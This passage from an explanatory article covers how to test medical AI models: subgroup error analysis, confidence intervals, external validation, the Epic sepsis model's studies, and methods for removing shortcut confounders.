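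2. Let a clustering program sort them by similarity into two groups, then into three, four and five.
3. For each number of groups, consider only those with more than 100 patients, and select the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose groups lie furthest apart, and ask a doctor what distinguishes the images.

Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error group. The same procedure failed to separate X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands with metal implants from those without. Implants appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, although the network's performance on images with implants was quite different from its average.

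Finding no suspicious group is only weak evidence that the model works well in all groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages a network to ignore differences in how an image was taken, so clustering its representations may miss these differences even if they cause errors. Conversely, a group selected for its high error rate will usually look worse than it is, so researchers should check that rate on new patients.

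### How many patients a subgroup needs

The hip fracture test set had only 38 subtle fractures. A sensitivity of 90% corresponds to about 34 of them. The Wilson interval, which is suitable for small groups, gives the range of true sensitivities compatible with finding *k* of *n* patients:

- centre = (*k* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) = 35.92 / 41.84 = 85.9%
- margin = 1.96 / (*n* + 3.84) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) = 0.0468 × √4.54 = 10.0%

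The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 76% to 96%. The overall sensitivity of 98.1% lies outside it, so the network is probably less sensitive to subtle fractures, but it could be missing between one in 25 and one in four of them. The more common formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would hide the difference because it gives an interval of 80% to 99%, which includes 98.1%. Even a perfect score on ten patients gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%.

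To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need roughly 140 patients with the disease in the subgroup. If 5% of the subgroup has the disease, they need to test about 2,800 of its members. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients, a random sample would need about 28,000 people, so it is usually more practical to recruit extra patients from small groups.

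Two further errors make gaps between subgroups look more certain than they are. The first is to compare the gap between the best and worst groups with zero. This gap is almost always above zero, even if the model works equally well for everyone, so researchers should compare it with the gap expected by chance. The second is to treat several images of one patient as independent. In the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues examined, the gap in false alarm rates expected by chance was about twice as large when they resampled whole patients rather than individual images.

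## Testing at other hospitals and removing a shortcut

Developers can run most of the earlier tests on data they already have. External validation needs new patients, but it gives the most direct evidence of how a model will do elsewhere. If the score drops because the model relied on a shortcut, developers can try several repairs, but most work only against a confounder they have already identified.

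### Designing the test

1. Freeze the model, including its parameters and the processing of its inputs. If a hospital first adjusts the model to its own patients, the result describes the adjusted version only.
2. Use independent patients, and include everyone who would receive a prediction in practice, not just the clear cases.
3. Fix the cut-off before seeing any results, as in any other test.
4. Include enough patients with the disease. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the AUC takes about four times as many positive cases. For the Indiana pneumonia set, that would be about 156 instead of 39. At a prevalence of 2%, it means testing about 8,000 people.
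5. Run a silent trial before anyone acts on the predictions. The model scores current patients from live records, clinicians do not see the scores, and researchers compare them with the outcomes later.

A silent trial can expose problems that old records hide. For example, a blood result that reached the ward an hour after the prediction may appear in an archive as if it had been available all along. Because clinicians don't see the predictions during a silent trial, the model also can't influence its own test. Otherwise, an alert might prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and if the study's definition of the disease includes those orders, the alert would help create the diagnosis used to judge it correct. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers still have to compare care with and without the alerts, ideally by assigning the alerts at random.

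It is hard to verify from a publication that a model's test data were independent of its training data. *New publication in BioData Mining* (Song, 2026) summarises a review of 48 studies of models that detect seizures in newborns from EEG. Song and two colleagues judged the risk of leakage to be high in 16.7% of the papers, which supplied 31.7% of the results. How researchers split their data explained about 60% of the variation in leakage, and leakage explained about 20% of the variation in reported performance. These are correlations between papers. The team did not test any detector on new babies, so the review does not show how far a given score would fall at another hospital. Only 22.9% of the papers reported that their code was available, so outsiders can seldom check the split.

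### Why a score changes at a new hospital

A lower score does not prove that a shortcut has failed. The table lists five explanations, several of which may apply at once.

| Explanation | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer or more common | Positive predictive value and calibration change, but AUC hardly does | Apply the prevalence correction and see whether the predicted risks fit again |
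| The patients differ, for example in age or severity | AUC changes in either direction | Reweight the original test patients to match the new hospital's mix, and score them again |
| The equipment differs | Performance changes with the device, even within one hospital | Examine the same people on both devices |
| The hospital defines the disease differently | The model disagrees with the new labels more than with the old ones | Apply both definitions to the same patients |
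| A shortcut no longer works | Errors concentrate in patients without the shortcut | Retrain with the link between shortcut and disease removed, and test both models |

The last check helps to show whether a shortcut or poor equipment made the model do worse. If a new scanner blurs the true sign of the disease, both models should do worse. If only the original model does worse, the link was probably responsible. Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal and unequal pneumonia rates followed this logic.

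A good result at one more hospital is also ambiguous. If a third hospital in the two-hospital example put hospital A's marker on every scan, the model would classify everyone as sick, and its AUC would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. But if it used the marker mainly in a department with very sick patients, the AUC could stay at 0.95. The covid-19 networks may have benefited from a similar overlap between shortcut and disease. Researchers should therefore test at hospitals where the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed, rather than at those whose data are easiest to get.

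### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

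*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

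Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports two replies from Epic. The company said that the low cut-off would be expected to produce more false alarms, and it cited a study of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. The first objection is weak because a higher cut-off would have missed even more patients and left the AUC unchanged, and the cut-off used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Lower mortality would matter more than any AUC, but an association does not show that the model caused it.

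Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals". Billing codes also don't show when sepsis began, which is a problem for a model that is supposed to warn of it.

### Predictions that followed the doctors

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. This shortcut exists at most hospitals, so testing at more of them would not expose it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) instead changed which predictions counted in the evaluation. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and took the highest score in each period. For comparison, they built a simple model that used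 vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before the first relevant test or treatment order | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 85% of the cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The predictions the Epic model made before those orders were no better than guessing.

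Only part of the last drop shows reliance on doctors' suspicion. Earlier predictions also use less information, which is probably why the simple model's AUC fell by 0.09. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, and the extra 0.06 is the better estimate of how much its performance depended on the orders. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC, because patients without sepsis typically stayed for days and had more time to reach a high score.

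Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said the team suspected that some of the data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An Epic spokesperson responded that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. The two statements are compatible, because an alert can speed up treatment by reminding staff of a suspicion they already have, even if it detects nothing new.

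### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The updated model performed better at every site than the old version, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

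| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so the new version seems to depend much less on their suspicion. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between sites mainly to the patients, because sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict and specialist centres treat more complex cases. That is plausible, but four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

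The cut-offs show why each hospital has to run its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of the cases. The researchers calculated the 60% without patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model is unreliable in that time without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model warned of about 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%).

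All four systems had tuned the model on their own earlier patients, so the study evaluated four local versions rather than one fixed model. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the sepsis definition required. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so a large distortion is less likely. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

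In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did have a silent period. They tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, which for patients with sepsis came from the last eight hours before onset. It was 0.62 when they tested hourly whether the current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this hourly measure, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53.

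Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour window, and got AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 at three sites and 0.75 at Michigan. Local tuning may explain some of the difference from Tuttle and colleagues' results. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours, so pooling all hours can raise a model's AUC if it gives high scores early in a stay.

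Even a correct alert is less useful if it comes late. In the Boston data, the median warning came two hours before the patient met the sepsis definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, a survey of 153 clinicians, suggests that this may be too late. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. The survey used only eight cases, so the average for all patients could be quite different.

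### Collecting balanced data

The most reliable fix is still to collect data from both sick and healthy patients at every hospital, in similar proportions across hospitals. Developers then don't have to know whether a marker, scanner or data format identifies the hospital, because none of these predicts the disease.

Adding data from more hospitals without balancing it can make a model perform worse. If every scan from one hospital carries the same marker, the marker cannot help a model predict disease. It can once the data include a second hospital with a different marker and a different disease rate. In *When More is Less*, Compton and colleagues (2023) trained models on pairs of chest X-ray collections. In 43% of the settings they tried, training on two hospitals instead of just one of them gave worse results for the group of patients on which the model performed worst. Balancing the data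 helped only in some cases.

### Reweighting and the worst group's loss

If new data are unavailable, developers can change how much each patient counts. In the two-hospital example, weighting each patient in the two groups of 450 by 0.56 and each patient in the two groups of 50 by 5 gives every group a total weight of 250, so the hospital no longer predicts the disease. This makes estimates less precise, because by a standard approximation the 1,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. Neither reweighting nor oversampling the small groups can help if a group is empty.

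Another option, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that fares worst:

choose the model that minimises max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ), where *L*ₖ is the average loss in group *k*

In the example, the four groups are the combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

| Model uses | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and sign | 0.25 | 1.67 |
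| Hospital only | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Sign only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects the first model, and Group DRO selects the last. A large network can make Group DRO ineffective by memorising the few patients in a small group. The training loss for those patients then approaches zero, so it no longer indicates that the model would fail on similar new patients.

### Penalising or separating the confounder

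Developers can also try to remove the confounder from the network's internal representation. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the hospital from that representation, and the network learns to make it fail:

total loss = disease loss − λ × hospital loss

Training adjusts the second classifier to lower the hospital loss and the rest of the network to raise it. The number λ sets how much weight raising this loss gets relative to diagnosing the disease.

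Feature separation keeps the information but divides it. One part of the representation must predict the disease and another the confounder, and a penalty discourages dependence between them:

total loss = average of the two prediction losses + λ × dependence between the parts

Both methods work less well when disease and confounder are strongly linked in the training data. In the two-hospital example, even a representation containing only the true diagnosis predicts the hospital with 90% accuracy, so the penalty also works against recognising the disease. Rebalancing removes this conflict, so it is worth combining with either method.

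### The 2026 benchmark

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared these methods, except Group DRO, on handwritten digits and two medical tasks. The medical tasks were detecting pleural effusion in X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder, and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial noise pattern added by the researchers as the confounder. The link between label and confounder held in 95% of the training images but was reversed in 95% of the images in the test below.

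| Method | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen | Training time, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 min |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 min |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Separation by distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |
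| Separation by mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.97 | 23 min |
| Separation by maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 min |
| Separation by maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.77 | 0.93 | 7 min or less |

The researchers recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, which measures linear and non-linear dependence. The combination outperforms rebalancing alone mainly on the eye scans, where the confounder was artificial. For effusion, the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

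The combination did remove more traces of the confounder. A simple classifier given the part of the representation used to diagnose effusion could predict the patient's sex with 67% accuracy after rebalancing and 54% after the combination. But as with race, such traces do not necessarily affect the diagnosis.

Maximum mean discrepancy probably gave weak results because, as used here, it compares the distributions of the two parts, not their dependence. If one part were an exact copy of the other, the distributions would match and the penalty would be about zero, even though the parts would be completely dependent. Mutual information, which does measure dependence, worked well even without rebalancing, so separation can work despite a strong link in the training data.

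The repairs also helped little when the link in training was moderate. For the digits, they brought no substantial gain until more than 85% of the images followed the link, though some methods helped with effusion at 70 to 85%.

Real data usually contain several confounders. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended separation by mutual information to two or three confounders at once. In one experiment, networks classified people as young or old from brain scans. Sex and source study were both correlated with age in the training data.

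| Method | Accuracy, link as in training | Accuracy, no link | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Rebalancing was almost as accurate as MIMM-X with the link reversed and clearly better without it, although Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X had the smallest drop. On chest X-rays with two confounders, the methods were practically equal in both tests. The stronger argument for MIMM-X is that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the brain-scan training set.

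### What each repair requires

| Repair | What developers must know in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect both classes at every hospital | Which sources could differ, but not which artefacts they leave | Slow and expensive |
| Rebalance or reweight | The confounder's value for every training patient | Relies on a few patients with rare combinations |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | The group of every training patient | The network may memorise small groups |
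| Adversarial penalty | The confounder's value for the training patients, and a suitable λ | May remove signs of the disease |
| Separate the features | The same as for the penalty | Depends on the measure of dependence and can be slow |

When developers choose λ or compare repaired models, they also need data from some patients who contradict the link, or the comparison will again favour models that use the shortcut. After a repair, they have to rerun all the tests, because a network that loses one shortcut may come to rely on another. Yang and colleagues also found that removing demographic information does not guarantee fairness at a new hospital.

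### Whether careful training is enough

Ordinary good practice may reduce some biases without a method designed to remove them. In *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) studied models that recognise Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism from brain scans. They called a model biased if its AUC differed between groups defined by sex, age, race or source study. A basic neural network showed significant differences in most comparisons. They then handled missing and skewed values more carefully, searched for better hyperparameters and combined several models. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.935 for Alzheimer's disease, and no difference between groups remained significant at the 1% level.

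Holm, Petersen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Bias in context* that a model may be unable to perform equally well for all groups on every measure, so reducing one gap can widen another. They also argued that which gaps are unacceptable is an ethical question, and that the answer depends on how the model is used. Missed cases may matter most in screening for heart disease, while false alarms also matter before an invasive procedure. They added that better training is unlikely to remove bias that comes from poor or unrepresentative data.

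In *Reply to Holm et al* (2023), Wang and colleagues agreed that the choice of measure depends on context. They pointed out that they had used six measures and claimed only that careful training reduces bias, not that it eliminates it. The two sides therefore disagree more about how promising the result is than about the facts.

The statistics justify less confidence than either side expressed. Each comparison used only five test sets, so even large gaps could fail to reach significance. When Wang and colleagues gave the basic network the same careful treatment, the difference between men and women in Alzheimer's disease had a *p*-value of 0.086, but its effect size was 0.69, on a scale where 0.4 conventionally counts as large. Equal AUCs also would not rule out a shortcut that works equally well in every group. The test participants came from the same collections as the training data, so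 the experiment could not show whether the smaller gaps would persist at a new hospital.
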